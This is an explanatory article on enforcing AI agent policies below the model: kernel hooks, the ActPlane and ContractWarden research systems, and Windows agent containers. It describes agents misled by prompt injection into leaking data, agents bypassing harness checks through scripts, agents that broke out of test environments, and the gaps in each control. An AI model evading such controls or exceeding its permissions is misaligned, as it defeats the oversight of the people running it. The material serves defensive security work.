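# Hardware and Operating-System Controls for AI Agents

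## Why agent rules are moving below the agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a file system, a web browser or a company's internal services. Whoever runs an agent usually wants to limit what it can do, and these limits are called its policy. For example, a policy might let a coding agent edit only the project folder, or let a support agent read one customer's record but not export the whole table. The easiest places to put a policy are the developer's instructions to the model and the harness, the software that passes the model context and carries out its tool calls. Since late 2025, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others have been building the limits into lower parts of the machine instead: the operating system, virtual machines, processors that encrypt their memory, and network cards that run their own software.

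NVIDIA and Microsoft give much the same reason for moving rules below the agent. "An agent cannot govern itself," NVIDIA (2026) wrote of its own agent software. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that under Microsoft's approach, developers define what an agent can reach and the operating system enforces those limits, so that nobody has to rely on instructions to the model.

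### From model output to network traffic

A language model only produces text. When an agent "runs a command", the model has written a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments, for example the shell and the command that starts a test suite. The harness reads the message, checks it against whatever rules it has, and starts a program. That program cannot access the disk or the network directly. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, to do something such as open a file, start a process or connect to an address. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* treats system calls as the standard example of a request that an operating system must authorize, where users and processes request access to files and sockets.

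If the kernel allows the call, the program does its work, and any data bound for another machine leaves through the network card. The harness copies the result into the model's context, the model writes its next message, and the loop repeats. When the model runs on a different server, as it often does, each turn of the loop also sends network traffic to that server.

By default, the kernel decides what a program can access mostly by the account it runs under. *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, from ilsoftware.it, explains that a Windows program normally inherits the permissions of the account that starts it. A PowerShell or Python process that an agent launches can therefore reach whatever the agent's user can reach, unless another control prevents it. Many agents do run under their users' accounts. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement in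 which the agent runs in the user's own session and its tool calls and code can run inside containers.

A model processes a rule in its prompt as text, along with the user's request, the web page it has just read and the last error message. Training makes output that breaks the rule less likely, but no mechanism prevents it.

A rule in the harness is firmer, because ordinary code applies it, but it covers only what the harness can detect. If the harness blocks the command that deletes files, the model can write a script that deletes the same files and ask to run it. The harness then detects only a request to start Python. A developer cannot solve this by listing every bad command in advance, because agents often generate new, complex code for each prompt. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) makes this point about generated code in its case for containment. The harness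 is also a program, and if it runs under the same account as the agent's tools, those tools may be able to change its settings or shut it down.

Harness checks are still useful because the harness has access to both the user's request and the proposed action, so it can require a person's confirmation before an email is sent. The kernel handles only the bytes being written to a socket. Engineers call this gap between a low-level event and its meaning for the task the semantic gap, and it widens as a rule moves further below the agent.

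### The layers under an agent

Six layers come up again and again in these designs:

- The harness controls what text reaches the model and which of the model's tool calls go ahead.
- The kernel controls each program's access to files, to other processes and to the network on one machine.
- The hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines, controls the memory, devices and processor time that each virtual machine gets.
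- The CPU controls which code runs with privileges and which parts of memory a program or virtual machine can address.
- The GPU, which usually runs the model itself, controls access to the memory that holds the model's weights and the text in process.
- The DPU, or data processing unit, is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system, and it controls the traffic that enters and leaves the server.

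For most of this list, "below" means that the lower layer can override the higher one. A kernel can kill the harness, and a hypervisor can pause a whole virtual machine, including its kernel. The DPU is an exception because it sits beside the host (the server or personal computer that runs the agent's code, including its operating system). It can cut off the host's traffic but can't control what the host's CPU does. Engineers call this kind of control out of band.

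Some CPUs and GPUs also offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of protected memory. The processor prevents even the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading or altering this memory, at least under the manufacturer's stated threat model. Unlike an ordinary program, one running inside a TEE does not have to trust the privileged software beneath it.

The layer that enforces a rule matters because it determines the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. A rule in the harness depends on the harness, the kernel, any hypervisor and the hardware. Moving the rule into the kernel removes the harness from that list. Moving it to a DPU also removes the host's kernel but adds the DPU's own operating system.

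NVIDIA similarly divides its products into an application layer (model, tools and data), a runtime layer that runs the agent and enforces access rules, and an infrastructure layer of hardware and network connections, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that in the data-centre version, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems run the models, its Vera CPUs run the agent software and tools, and its BlueField-4 DPUs handle monitoring and enforcement separately.

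### Anderson's three tests

The theory behind these designs is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to make that safe. The panel's answer was published in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a "malicious user" who had legitimate access and could write and run any program. An agent with a shell is in much the same position, whether or not it is malicious.

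The panel's central proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson pictured the list as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file or a device. Each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the object. In a coding agent's row, the cell for the project folder might hold "read, write", the cell for the compiler might hold "execute", and the cell for the user's private documents might be empty.

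Anderson then laid down three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough to verify, so that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

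Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a partial reference monitor. But to read or write to a device, the program had to call on the operating system, and most of that ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It was also not tamperproof, since several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. Anderson thought that every other commercial system of the day was open to similar criticism.

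The same tests apply to agents. A rule in the prompt fails all of them: hostile text can override it, nothing forces the model to apply it, and no one can exhaustively analyse a large neural network. A harness rule fails the "always invoked" test when a script opens files without going through the harness. A kernel rule does much better on that test because programs reach files and sockets through the kernel, but the Linux kernel is hard to analyse fully because it has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than GCOS III. A DPU is harder for an agent to tamper with because it is separate hardware, but its rules apply only to traffic that crosses it, so they don't cover the deletion of a file on the host's own disk.

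The Air Force had used "tiger teams" to break into systems, and every such effort that Anderson's panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson also argued that if one had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown. The same caution applies to a vendor's sandbox that has survived a round of testing.

The report outlined two ways to build what it called a security kernel, the software part of the reference monitor. The kernel could sit inside a single shared operating system, or beneath several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Anderson also recommended studying a third design, which would spread operating-system functions across physically separate machines. Today's kernel controls, microVMs (small virtual machines, each with its own kernel) and DPUs correspond fairly closely to these three designs.

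Anderson left several risks outside the reference monitor by assuming that the system had identified its users correctly, that guards and locks protected the equipment, that communications with users were secure and that the hardware worked. Some of those assumptions are in doubt when an agent runs on a rented cloud server.

### Four threats

Securing agents involves at least four separate problems, and a control that addresses one may not help with another.

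Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes cross-prompt injection, in which malicious content in a document or on-screen element can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. The attack requires no mistake by the user and no ordinary software bug, because the model is following text that came from an attacker.

An agent can exceed its scope to finish a task even without an attacker. NVIDIA (2026) says an agent "can complete its assignment and still cross a security boundary." Help Net Security reports that, according to NVIDIA, agents may stray when they encounter a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions, and that long-running tasks add to the risk.

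The kernel handles a misled agent and an overreaching one in the same way. In both cases a program requests something that the policy either permits or forbids, and a lower layer can refuse a forbidden request regardless of why the model made it. This does not help when the harmful act falls within the agent's permissions. If an agent may read a file and may send mail, the kernel has no obvious basis for stopping it from mailing that file to the wrong person.

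An attacker, or an agent that has escaped its sandbox, can switch off kernel rules once it controls the host's operating system. This is the main argument for putting a monitor on a separate card, and NVIDIA claims that its DPU software remains trustworthy even when the host's resources are not.

Lastly, the operator or cloud provider can be dishonest. The company that owns the servers can administer the hypervisor, configure the DPU and open the case, and it might want to read a customer's data or quietly weaken a customer's policy. TEEs address this threat by shielding the code and data inside them from the host. They don't confine the agent as a sandbox does, so a malicious document can still trick an agent in encrypted memory into sending the customer's files away. A TEE can support agent policy by holding the program that checks the rules, so that the operator cannot change it unnoticed.

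| Layer | Misled agent | Agent exceeding its scope | Compromised host | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Partly: filters text, asks a person | Partly: checks tool calls | No | No |
| Kernel | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No | No |
| Hypervisor | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Partly: can survive the loss of a virtual machine's kernel | No |
| CPU with a TEE | No | No | Protects data and code in memory | Same, under the stated threat model |
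| GPU with a TEE | No | No | Protects the model and its data in memory | Same, under the stated threat model |
| DPU | Limits network access | Limits network access | Still controls traffic | No, if the operator runs the card |

### October 2025 to December 2026

Microsoft, the first of the two to move, announced separate Windows accounts for agents on 16 October 2025, along with an "agent workspace" that gives an agent its own desktop. By 17 November it had begun a gradual rollout to volunteer testers, according to its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). The separate account fixes a problem with applying Anderson's scheme to agents. The scheme allowed a program whatever its user was allowed, which works for a program that does one predictable thing, but an agent asked to rename some photographs needs only a small part of its user's authority. With its own account, the agent can have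 its own row in the matrix.

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers. Developers specify what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* reported that Microsoft's documentation warned against treating the preview's profiles as security boundaries yet. Microsoft made the containers generally available on 7 October, but Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) noted that controls for distinguishing an agent's activity from an employee's, and for managing policies centrally, would come later.

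NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. It combines OpenShell, an open-source runtime that sandboxes agents, with Sentry, a monitor that runs on a DPU. As motivation, NVIDIA (2026) cited reports from several leading AI developers that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits. The company compared its approach to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page in a sandbox rather than relying on web developers to behave well.

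A fuller design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, followed on 21 October, and on 1 December NVIDIA named CrowdStrike, IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among the companies that had adopted OpenShell. OpenShell does not require the separate hardware and runs on ordinary x86 and Arm processors. Sentry, however, was available only on NVIDIA's own servers at the September launch, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*.

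## Linux kernel hooks that check what an agent does

The Linux kernel can check a program's actions at several points, with different information available at each. Suppose a coding agent runs a Python script that opens `/project/.env`, a file of passwords and access keys, and then connects to a server on the internet.

### One file and one connection

To open the file, Python makes a system call named `openat`. It puts a number that identifies the call into one processor register and the arguments into others. One argument is the memory address where the file's name starts, because the name itself doesn't fit in a register.

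The kernel first runs any seccomp filters attached to the process. Seccomp ("secure computing") is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program may make. A filter is a small program that reads the call number and register values and returns an instruction to allow the call, log it, return an error, refer it to a supervising program or kill the process. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter may not follow a pointer into memory. A filter can therefore detect that Python is trying to open a file, but not which file. The restriction prevents a race in which another thread changes the file name in memory after the filter checks it but before the kernel uses it.

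Next, the kernel looks up the name and finds the file's inode, the record that identifies the file regardless of the name used to reach it. It checks the ordinary permissions, which depend on the account that Python runs under. If those allow the access, the kernel reaches a hook, a point where added code can inspect an operation and sometimes refuse it. The hook is part of the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework. The kernel calls the modules on each hook's list in an order set by its configuration, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Modules*. A module can now use the kernel's own record of the file, so changing the name in Python's memory makes no difference. If a module refuses, Python gets an error. Otherwise it gets a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file in later reads and writes.

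The connection takes several system calls to create a socket, connect it and send data. A seccomp filter can block Python from creating any sockets, but it can't check the destination, which is again in memory and passed as a pointer. The LSM hook for connecting receives the destination as an IP address and a port number. The program has usually looked up the domain name by then, so a rule about "github.com" needs another component to translate the name.

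### What each mechanism can refuse

Seccomp is useful for blocking system calls that an agent's tools never need, since any available call could expose a kernel bug to attack. But the Linux kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", and recommends combining it with other controls, such as a Linux Security Module (LSM), to enforce rules about behaviour and information flow.

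Landlock is a Linux Security Module (LSM) that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. A harness can use it to list the folders that its tools may read or write and the network ports they may use, then give up access to all others before it starts the tools. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes several gaps. Network rules name a port but not a server, so a rule that allows port 443 allows every ordinary HTTPS site. Files that the process opened before the restrictions began stay usable. Landlock also can't yet restrict some file operations, including changing a file's permissions or owner.

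Landlock's coverage depends on the kernel version. In the March 2026 edition of his guide, Salaün listed network rules for TCP ports only. The October edition adds rules for UDP, which most domain-name lookups use, and limits on capabilities, the separate privileges into which Linux divides the administrator's authority. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports, and his sample code continues without a sandbox if Landlock is missing. That is reasonable for a desktop program that uses Landlock as extra protection, but a harness that relies on Landlock to contain an agent should refuse to start without it.

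The fourth mechanism, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a system for tracing agents' use of files, explains that a kernel component called the verifier analyses each program before the kernel accepts it. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory access is safe. The program can store information between events in tables called maps. Privileged users can attach eBPF programs to LSM hooks to set rules for the whole machine, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*. Normally the program returns 0 to allow an operation and an error code to deny it. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that these meanings are reversed when an administrator attaches the program to a single group of processes,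 so a filter copied from one setting to the other would do the opposite of what its author intended.

These mechanisms also differ in how they treat child processes, which matters because agents constantly start shells that start other programs. A child inherits its parent's seccomp filters and keeps them when it runs a different program, according to Void Linux's *seccomp*. Landlock restrictions pass to children in the same way. A child can add its own restrictions, up to 16 layers, and every layer must permit a file access. No process can remove a layer once it applies. An eBPF program on an LSM hook runs for every process on the machine, so it needs code to recognise the agent's processes, usually by copying a parent's record to each new child.

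### Rules that depend on earlier events

An access matrix or a list of permitted folders and ports treats a repeated request the same way every time. Many rules for agents depend on what the agent has already done. Under "run tests before committing", `git commit` is allowed just after a successful test, but not if the agent has since edited the code. Under "do not send data read from this file", the agent may read `.env` to start an application and may use the network to download packages, but it may not send the contents of `.env` over the network. A static list could enforce this rule only by banning the reading or the networking altogether.

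*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these rules are. The study covered 84 instruction files, in which developers tell coding agents how to behave, from 64 popular software projects. It classed 1,361 of 2,116 statements as rules, with language models doing most of the labelling and people checking a sample of 100 statements. Of those rules, 17% concerned reasoning or style, which leave no trace in the operating system, and 38% concerned the contents of files. Another 29% depended on a single event, such as pushing code to the main branch. The remaining 16% depended on the order of events or the origin of data, but 81% of the projects had at least one such rule.

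To enforce them, the kernel has to keep a record of what has happened. For ordering rules, it can store a yes-or-no value. For data rules, it can attach labels to processes and files and copy the labels wherever the data might go, a technique called information-flow control. The following pseudocode sets out a policy with one rule of each type:

```
# Secrets stay on this machine
file "/project/.env" starts with the label SECRET

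when process P reads file F:     add F's labels to P
when process P writes file F:    add P's labels to F
when process P starts child C:   copy P's labels to C
when process P connects or sends data:
    if P has the label SECRET: refuse

# No commit without a passing test
at the start:                        tests_passed = no
when "go test" exits with status 0:  tests_passed = yes
when a process writes a .go file:    tests_passed = no
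when a process starts "git commit":
    if tests_passed = no: refuse and report "run the tests first"
```

Suppose the agent edits `server.go` and runs the tests, and one fails. The test program exits with status 1, so `tests_passed` stays at "no". The agent then writes a script, `build.sh`, that compiles the project and commits the result. A harness that searches tool calls for "git commit" finds only a request to run `build.sh`. But the script has to start `git` through the kernel, where the rule blocks the commit.

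For the secrets rule, suppose one program copies `.env` into `notes.txt` and another tries to upload `notes.txt`. The first program gains the SECRET label when it reads `.env`, and `notes.txt` gains it when the program writes the copy. The second program gains the label by reading `notes.txt`, so it can't connect. The kernel applies these labels without examining the data, because a process may pass on anything it has read.

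### ActPlane: the agent declares the rules

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to enforce policies of this kind. They had found that only 26% of the rules with effects visible in files or system events named every command and path they depended on. For the rest, someone has to work out that "the test suite" means `go test` in a given project, or which folder holds the "upstream source". ActPlane has the agent translate these rules, because the agent has already read the project's files and the user's request.

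Each rule names a source (a program, file or network address), an operation, and one of three responses for when something from the source attempts the operation. "Block" refuses the operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process just afterwards, and "notify" lets the operation go ahead but tells the agent about the rule. A rule can also include a condition on earlier events and a reason in plain English.

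A compiler outside the kernel turns the rules into compact tables, and an eBPF engine of about 1,800 lines of C checks events against them. These events are starting programs, opening, reading, writing and deleting files, and connecting to the network. Each process, file or address has a 64-bit number with one bit per label, so the engine can add labels with a single bitwise OR. The engine can hold 128 rules.

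ActPlane uses LSM hooks for "block" and tracepoints for "kill". Tracepoints report events but can't refuse them, so there is a risk that someone writes a rule that requires refusing an event the kernel can only observe. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) presents a compiler called BPFENCE that distinguishes the two types of event and rejects policies the kernel cannot enforce.

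An agent that writes its own rules might write weak ones, so ActPlane treats rules differently depending on when they arrive. A privileged process loads the rules of the user, the operator or a parent agent before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. It can add rules while it runs, but only for itself and its descendants. If D is a group of related processes, its policy is:

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local rules(D)

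A checker in the kernel rejects any update that would remove an inherited rule or create a label that satisfies an exception to one. A hijacked agent could therefore drop the rules it wrote for itself, but not inherited ones. Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for the inherited rules. They describe the agent's own rules as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

When Linux refuses an operation, the program normally gets a short error code. An agent can easily mistake that for a broken disk or a wrong path and try another way to do the same thing. ActPlane's kernel engine instead reports the number of the rule that was broken, and software outside the kernel looks up the reason and writes it to a file. The harness then passes that reason to the model, for example that it must run the tests before committing.

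To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules and had an agent write five scenarios for each, two that followed the rule and three that broke it. One violation was a direct tool call, another happened inside a script, and the last hid the forbidden action in a file that looked harmless. They replayed each scenario, let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps, and used a language model to judge the outcome. They compared ActPlane with a language model that screened each tool call, pattern matching on tool calls, and FIDES, which tracks labels inside the harness. They also tested a version of ActPlane that gave no explanations.

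| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant runs left alone (of 76) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

ActPlane outperformed the tool-call systems mainly on violations inside scripts and hidden files. The version without explanations detected almost as many violations (75% against 77%), but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases, compared with 98% when it got a reason. The version with explanations raised false alarms on 18 compliant runs, compared with 1 for the version without. Rules broader than the original instruction caused 17 of the 18.

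However, the scoring favours systems that send messages. The judge was told to count a notification as a success if it identified the violation and the agent could read it, even though "notify" doesn't stop the action. Across all 607 rules that Zheng and colleagues had a model translate for ActPlane, 66% of the clauses only notified. The 75.8% therefore mostly measures whether the agent found out about a violation and could correct it, and would overstate how often ActPlane prevents one.

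A second test, more informative about prevention, used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace tasks that push an agent towards harmful acts such as leaking credentials. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. With it, the kernel stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those tasks (74%), but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe. A separate model wrote the rules for each task before the agent started, using only the task description, so the result is little evidence of how well ActPlane handles a harmful instruction that the agent encounters partway through, for example on a web page.

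In the reported tests, ActPlane with 32 rules loaded added 1.9% to the time needed to replay 68 tool actions and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule was triggered in these measurements. Individual operations slowed down much more. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, but agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes seconds per turn.

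### ContractWarden: a person authorizes the limits

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, start from the view that a policy should not depend on the agent's judgement at all. Their system has a much smaller vocabulary. A person lists the files and folders that matter, called assets, and the contract gives each of them one of three settings:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks operations such as opening, creating, deleting or renaming.
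- `no_egress` lets the agent use the file locally but takes away network access from any process that the file's contents might have reached.

A model can suggest the settings from the assets' names and descriptions, and a person then confirms every setting. The software rejects a contract that leaves out an asset, lists one twice, or includes one that the person never declared.

Cui and colleagues also wanted to prevent the agent's code from running before its limits were in place. Their launcher creates the process but holds it behind what they call an execution gate. The launcher obtains a handle for that specific process, because Linux reuses process numbers and a number alone might later refer to a different process. A privileged service checks the handle and the contract, installs the rules in the kernel, reads them back and only then opens the gate. If any step fails, the process never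 starts its work.

After that, eBPF programs on LSM hooks enforce the contract. ContractWarden gives each process or file x a state S(x) = ⟨L(x), E(x)⟩, where L(x) is a set of bits recording which tasks have influenced x, and E(x) is a single bit that means "no network". When a process P reads an object O, the kernel updates the process:

S(P) ← S(P) ⊔ S(O)

The symbol ⊔ means that a bit is set in the result if it was set in either input. Writing updates the object's state from the process's state in the same way. Bits are never removed, so a program can't clear its record by passing data through a temporary file or a pipe. ContractWarden checks the network bit when a process creates a socket, when it connects the socket and when it sends data. The check on sending is needed because a program might open its connection before reading the protected file.

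Cui and colleagues ran 19 tests 30 times each in random order, and all 570 runs passed. The tests checked whether tasks stay separate from one another, whether labels spread through files, pipes and local sockets, whether the system blocks both new and existing connections, and what happens when a contract is invalid or Linux reuses a process number. Repeating the tests helps expose failures that depend on timing, but it doesn't add new kinds of attack. A test that passes 30 times in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. One of the 19 tests only confirms the documented limit that a rule on a folder reaches 31 levels down but not 32.

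Cui and colleagues wrote the tests from their own list of threats. They did not test realistic agent workloads, and they did not study whether people choose sensible settings or start approving everything out of fatigue. The prototype also leaves out undeclared files, some channels between processes, and rules that allow one network destination but not another.

Cui and colleagues compared ContractWarden with ActPlane less thoroughly, running a fixed version of ActPlane once on each of the 19 tests. ActPlane passed 9, partly passed 4 and failed 3, and the other 3 were unsupported or not directly comparable. One of the main gaps was that ActPlane had no check at the moment of sending. Cui and colleagues caution that their tests fit ContractWarden's design better and leave out much of what ActPlane can express.

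They measured overhead on programs that do little except open and read files:

| Platform | ContractWarden | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 12% to 13% | 33% to 61% |
| Physical computer | 36% to 62% | 137% to 179% |

These figures are consistent with ActPlane's own 1.9% to 8.4%, because a program that only opens files triggers the check constantly, while an agent or a compiler spends most of its time on other work. In a separate measurement, loading ContractWarden slowed file access by 8% to 14% even for a process it wasn't controlling, so it would also slow file access for other programs on the same machine.

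### Who should write the policy

ActPlane and ContractWarden both use a model to draft rules, and both fix the binding rules before the agent starts. They differ in what makes a rule binding. ActPlane treats a rule that loads first as higher authority, whether a person or another model wrote it, and a model wrote all the rules in the OpenAgentSafety test. In ContractWarden, a rule becomes binding only if a person confirms it.

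The argument for ActPlane's approach is that most of the rules in its survey need knowledge of the project, and few people would write them by hand. A model took 34 minutes to turn the 607 rules that ActPlane's kernel engine could enforce into 1,283 lines, at about three cents a rule. Everything compiled after at most one retry, but the false alarms showed that a rule that compiles can still be too broad. ContractWarden's three settings are easy to review, but they can't express a rule like "run tests before committing".

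The better choice probably depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent commits code without testing it, someone can run the tests later, so a rule that the agent wrote for itself is good enough. Nobody can recall a password once it has left the machine, so a person's confirmation is worth the extra work. An operator using ActPlane could also require a person to approve the rules that load before the agent starts. Cui and colleagues suggest combining tools instead, with Landlock or a container for the outer limits, ContractWarden for sensitive files and the agent's own software for explanations.

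### Limits of checks inside the kernel

Every check described so far runs in the same kernel that serves the agent's programs, so none survives an attack that takes over that kernel. Both research teams exclude that case from their claims. Seccomp makes a takeover less likely, and microVMs address the problem by giving the agent a separate kernel. ActPlane's small engine seems to do well on Anderson's third test, that people must be able to analyse the mechanism completely, but its guarantees also depend on the whole kernel. Zheng and colleagues argue that bugs in their compiler can weaken only the agent's own rules. That claim seems too strong, because the binding rules are compiled too.

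A check also covers only the operations its author planned for. An ActPlane rule that matches the program name `git` misses a different program that does the same job, although the kernel can still check that program's file and network access. Of the 28 unsafe OpenAgentSafety cases that ActPlane didn't stop, some involved harmful chat messages or file contents, which are outside ActPlane's scope. In others, the agent got a service to make the change, for example in a database running in a separate container, where ActPlane had no hook.

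Labels also tend to spread too far. If a process reads one line of a protected file and then writes an unrelated report, the report gets the label, and any process that reads the report inherits the restriction. This can stop an agent from working at all. If a tool reads a `no_egress` file and returns the text to the harness through a pipe, ContractWarden's rules would label the harness too, and the harness could no longer contact a model on another server. An ActPlane rule can exempt the model's address, but then the secret can reach the model's provider. Neither system fully solves the problem of removing labels safely. ActPlane lets whoever writes a rule clear that rule's labels, and suggests starting a fresh process when too many build up. ContractWarden leaves removal to a future trusted mechanism. It can also track only 64 tasks at a time, and it can't yet safely reuse a slot because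 an old file might still carry the previous task's bit.

Finally, an administrator can detach eBPF programs or change the tables they depend on. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who have the privilege to manage eBPF from their threat model, and Cui and colleagues assume that the agent never gets administrator rights. Cui and colleagues' assumption fails on machines where developers let their agents install software with those rights, as many do. With Landlock, even a privileged process cannot lift restrictions that already apply to it, but an administrator can still start the next agent without them.

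## Agent accounts and containers in Windows, macOS and phones

The Linux controls described so far attach rules to processes. Windows ties most permissions to accounts, so an agent that runs under its user's account gets that user's access.

Sharing an account also makes the logs ambiguous. Suppose an agent working for Maria deletes a spreadsheet. If Windows logs the deletion, the entry names Maria's account. An investigator can't tell from the entry whether Maria deleted the file, the agent misunderstood her, or a malicious document misled the agent. One of Microsoft's security goals is that every action of an agent should be distinguishable from a user's.

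Microsoft has since released separate agent accounts, as well as Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which can confine a single program more tightly than an account does.

### Separate accounts and the agent workspace

An agent account is a standard Windows account, so it has no administrator rights. The agent workspace is a separate Windows session, so the agent can click through programs on its own desktop while the user does something else. Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent that operates apps by clicking, typing and scrolling, was the first to use this workspace.

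An administrator has to turn the feature on, and the setting then applies to everyone who uses the PC. If the agent needs files from the user's profile, Windows can give it read and write access to the Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In the first preview, the only way to withdraw that access was to switch the whole feature off. Later preview builds ask the user for consent and offer three settings for each agent: always allow, ask every time, or never allow.

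Each setting covers all six folders, so an agent that needs to rename photographs in Pictures also gets write access to any tax returns in Documents. The agent account can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, and any app installed for all users. The PC's owner can limit access to an app by installing it only for particular accounts.

Microsoft says that agents that integrate with Windows must be signed by a trusted source, so that Windows can block any that turn out to be malicious. Some of Microsoft's other principles seem to be goals rather than features of the preview. One is a tamper-evident log that Windows could use to verify what an agent did. Another is that administrators should have no special access to an agent that works for someone else. This second goal looks hard to meet because a Windows administrator can install software that runs in the kernel.

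### Declaring access in MXC

A separate account and desktop are a lot of machinery for running one script. With MXC, a developer lists what a program may reach, and MXC translates the list into the controls of whichever type of container the developer chooses. The developer can write the list in JSON, a common text format for settings, or build it in code. This TypeScript fragment adapts an example from Microsoft's documentation for the June 2026 preview:

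```typescript
const config = createConfigFromPolicy({
  version: '0.6.0-alpha',
  filesystem: {
    readonlyPaths:  ['C:\\Tools\\node'],
    readwritePaths: ['C:\\Work\\shop'],
  },
  network: { allowOutbound: false },
  timeoutMs: 30_000,
});
```

The program may read its tools, edit the `shop` folder and run for 30 seconds, but it may not use the network. The developer then adds the command to run. MXC sets up the container, runs the command inside it and returns the output. According to Clubic, the agent can't change its own permissions.

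A complete list is hard to write because programs open many files that their users never think about. MXC therefore has three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same operations and records them in a report, so the developer can see what the policy is missing. Permissive mode records the operations but lets them through.

The personal notes page *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* also describes an audit option that records what a trusted tool accesses and generates a policy from the recording. The sandbox is off during the recording, and Microsoft's instructions warn against using the option on untrusted code. If the tool is an agent and a malicious document misleads it during the recording, the new policy may permit the actions the agent was misled into taking, so a person should read the policy before using it.

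### How the containers differ

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, went through the source code that Microsoft published in June and described how each type of container works.

A process container is the lightest type and the default. On Windows it uses AppContainer, an existing feature that gives a program its own security identity with almost no access. MXC gives that identity the permissions in the policy, such as internet access, and opens the listed folders to it. The newest versions of Windows can do this in one system call. On older versions, the standard June build edited the access lists on the user's files and had to undo the edits later, even after a crash.

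MXC creates the program in a suspended state, attaches limits on things such as the clipboard and simulated keystrokes, and then lets it run. ContractWarden's execution gate also keeps a program from running before its limits are in place, but on Linux. MXC also gives the program a fresh set of environment variables, so a password stored in the harness's environment doesn't leak into the container.

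A session container runs the agent under a separate Windows account with its own desktop and clipboard, so by default Windows keeps the user's profile, personal settings and stored secrets away from the agent. MXC has to share each permitted folder explicitly. In the preview, Windows extended each grant to everything beneath the folder, so sharing the top of a drive would have exposed the whole drive. Microsoft added a filter that drops requests to share such folders, but comments in the code describe it as an emergency measure and list ways of writing a path that it misses. The preview code left the account's exact privileges to be set by a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released.

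A Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) container runs Linux software on Windows. WSL runs a Linux kernel in a virtual machine, and MXC makes the permitted Windows folders available inside it. This suits coding agents whose compilers and tools are built for Linux.

A microVM uses the processor's virtualization features to separate the agent's code from Windows. Microsoft recommends microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, citing language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. MXC supports two designs, NanVix and Hyperlight. NanVix copies the permitted files into the virtual machine and copies the writable ones back when the program ends. Hyperlight runs Python code and returns the virtual machine to a clean saved state before each run.

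MXC can also start Windows Sandbox, a full disposable copy of Windows. But in the June code, MXC reused the same copy for several runs, so one script's changes could affect the next.

By October 2026, these features had reached different stages:

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Preview for volunteer testers since November 2025 |
| Process containers | Generally available since 7 October on Windows 11, with versions for macOS and Linux |
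| Session containers | Included in the October release, Windows only |
| WSL containers | Included in the October release |
| MicroVMs | Experimental |
| Central rules for process containers, set by administrators | Announced, not yet available |
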